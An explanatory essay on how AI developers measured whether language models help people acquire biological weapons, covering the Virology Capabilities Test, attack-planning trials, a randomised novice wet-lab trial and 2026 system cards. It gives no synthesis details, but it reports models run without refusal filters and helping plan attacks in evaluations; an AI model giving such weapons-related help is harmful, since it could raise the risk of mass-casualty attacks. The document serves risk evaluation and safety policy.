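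AI models acquire biological knowledge largely as a side effect of general training. They learn it from the papers, books and online discussions in their training data, as Anthropic explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

### Two decisions made in doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which none of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the company's threshold for help with weapons. Acting early gave the company time to test the protections before they were essential. Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

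The evidence in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 was mixed:

| Test | Opus 4's result | Mark for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.53 times the control group's score | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | Above 0.80 |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
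| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | Expert average of 22.1% |

Opus 4 passed only two of the five marks. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and did slightly better than Opus 4 on the knowledge questions. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte thought Opus 4 substantially raised the risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people.

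In the planning trial, each participant had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. This 2.53-fold uplift was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company considered it too close to rule out danger. Each group had only eight to ten people, so the true uplift could easily have been above the threshold. However, every participant's plan had critical failures.

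In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that the upper mark, five times the control group's 25%, would be 125%. No model could have reached that unless scores can exceed 100%. Outsiders can't tell whether they can, because Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated it as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that the improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together have put the model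 above it.

The new tests alone would hardly have justified the decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. It set a new best score at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, but still scored below the median expert's 42%. Its clearest gain was on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5.

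Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that a beginner would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its errors could have wasted months of a moderately experienced person's work.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. Before OpenAI's decision, Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' evaluations and did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests were too weak to rule this out.

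### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about solving problems that come up in virology experiments, often with an image to interpret. SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers people couldn't find online. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026).

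Strict marking partly explains the experts' low average. In the version Anthropic uses, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has five statements and errors are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get 22% of questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who is right 89% of the time will get 56% (0.89⁵). Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in 2026. On these assumptions, its lead over the experts is real, but the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in scores.

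Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative than other public tests of biological risk because it tests practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. But they think a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails probably can't help much, while a model that passes may or may not be useful to a novice with a real experiment. On a separate set of 350 virology questions, GPT-4o, released in 2024, already beat the human average of 40%.

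### Planning and computer tasks

Planning trials are closer to real use because they measure what people achieve with a model. Their results have changed as models improved. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own, that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone.

In a larger study, novices did biology tasks on a computer. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

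A sceptical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the novices' underlying accuracy at about 5% without a model and 17% with one. The ratio between these is 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The assisted novices did much better but still got most answers wrong, which is more reassuring in biology than it would be in hacking, where an attacker can often check each answer immediately.

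### Novices in a laboratory

Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 in which eight people did basic tasks. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without a model. The company then helped sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by the research group Active Site. The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, and the virus they used was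 harmless. The only teaching they received was safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The models were the best that three companies offered at the time: Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several from OpenAI, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in August. All ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

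The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
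| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

P is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The pooled estimate combines all five tasks, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

The models did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the assisted group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. The assisted group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These gains are modest but consistent. The main outcome could not have detected them because only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks.

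The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out that mid-2025 models doubled a novice's chances. The results do make a fivefold improvement look unlikely, at least for similar people and tasks.

No completed successor with newer models appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

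### Why the scores and the laboratory disagreed

The obvious explanation is that the work takes hands-on skill. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them and handle them without contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe.

Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's inexperience is weak protection. They and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. That experience is useful evidence about how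 people learn these skills, but it doesn't measure how many novices would succeed.

Bad advice from the models was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the conversations and notebooks from one of the core tasks. Before starting the practical work, people had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the assisted group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

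But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate in the practical part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the original 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been unusually capable, so the others might have failed anyway. Still, much of the failure happened at a step where a good model should have been most useful.

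Novices also ask different questions from the experts who write tests. A test question includes the relevant details in the correct terms, but a beginner may leave out the detail that matters and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the assisted group never showed a model a picture of their work. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of access was not the only thing holding people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poorly written requests much better and no longer make several of the 2025 models' serious mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift even if novices had learned nothing about using AI.

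OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that tests built on images from published papers may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's new test, which has 100 routine tasks based on raw data, should be a better guide to whether a model can help with an experiment, although the model still answers on a computer.

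### How much proof to wait for

A readiness reviewer would have been more sceptical of Opus 4's abilities than Anthropic was in May 2025, and judging by the trial, Anthropic's alarm was probably premature. On the unified scale of Vasquez and colleagues, a written test supports level 3, proof of principle on benchmarks. A much higher level would require evidence from a relevant environment, which for laboratory help means a laboratory. The trial took place in one and included Opus 4, but its main outcome showed no benefit. The upper limit of 2.62 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable, although the trial measured completion of a few simplified tasks, not the ability to carry out an attack.

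A premature alarm gets in the way of legitimate research. It can also be hard to reverse, because a developer needs evidence of safety to justify removing safeguards. By June 2026, Anthropic would have placed Mythos 5 over the threshold by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". Such evidence seems hard to get, because models now pass most of the written tests and a trial with nine successes can't rule out a moderate effect.

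The case against waiting for proof in operation is stronger for biological risk, though. Hospitals could compare the sepsis alarm's warnings with what happened to thousands of patients and then correct the alarm, but a single biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could correct anything.

Even laboratory evidence comes late. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then the company had released Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had waited for the trial, Opus 4 would have lacked the stronger protections for most of its time as a leading model.

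The trial also measured typical novices, who could work on the tasks only during their sessions. OpenAI's specialists were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not estimate the worst case well. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one process.

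The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only informed opinion, and the same project's forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a modest chance of such uplift is enough to justify safeguards as narrow as Anthropic's, which target requests connected with weapons and add only moderately to the cost of running the model.

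Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore right to act before they had proof, even if Opus 4 turned out to be less useful to novices than its test scores suggested. Laboratory trials are better suited to deciding how strict safeguards should be, and when to relax them, than to deciding whether to introduce them. Ho and Berg suggest running trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running one for every model would be too expensive.

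### The 2026 system cards

By 2026, developers routinely treated new models as dangerous in biology. OpenAI did so in August for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models used for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

High scores on written tests had become routine too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the Beam model among the best on the VCT's text-only questions, where experts averaged 21.1%. Beam's developers caution that the test measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not whether a model could carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A second test they used also measures knowledge, covering laboratory methods and troubleshooting for human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

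The difficult question for Anthropic was now whether its models had reached a higher threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. The strongest evidence in the June system card for Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a disease. Three of the teams included experts on plant disease. Two of the three teams without such experts beat all the teams that had them on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

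Six teams are a small sample, and the graders had to guess how much time the model saved because no team worked without it. But the exercise suggests that Mythos 5 may help trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack, work outside their own field. The novice trial could not have detected this danger.

Other results were less worrying. Five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The model made over-optimistic plans, rarely came up with new ideas and sometimes carried out instructions even after noticing a scientific error in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, AI tends to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

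Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It could not check before release whether the model's biological designs would work. It nevertheless gave the public version, Fable 5, filters that block advanced biological research, and began arranging unfiltered access for researchers it had vetted.
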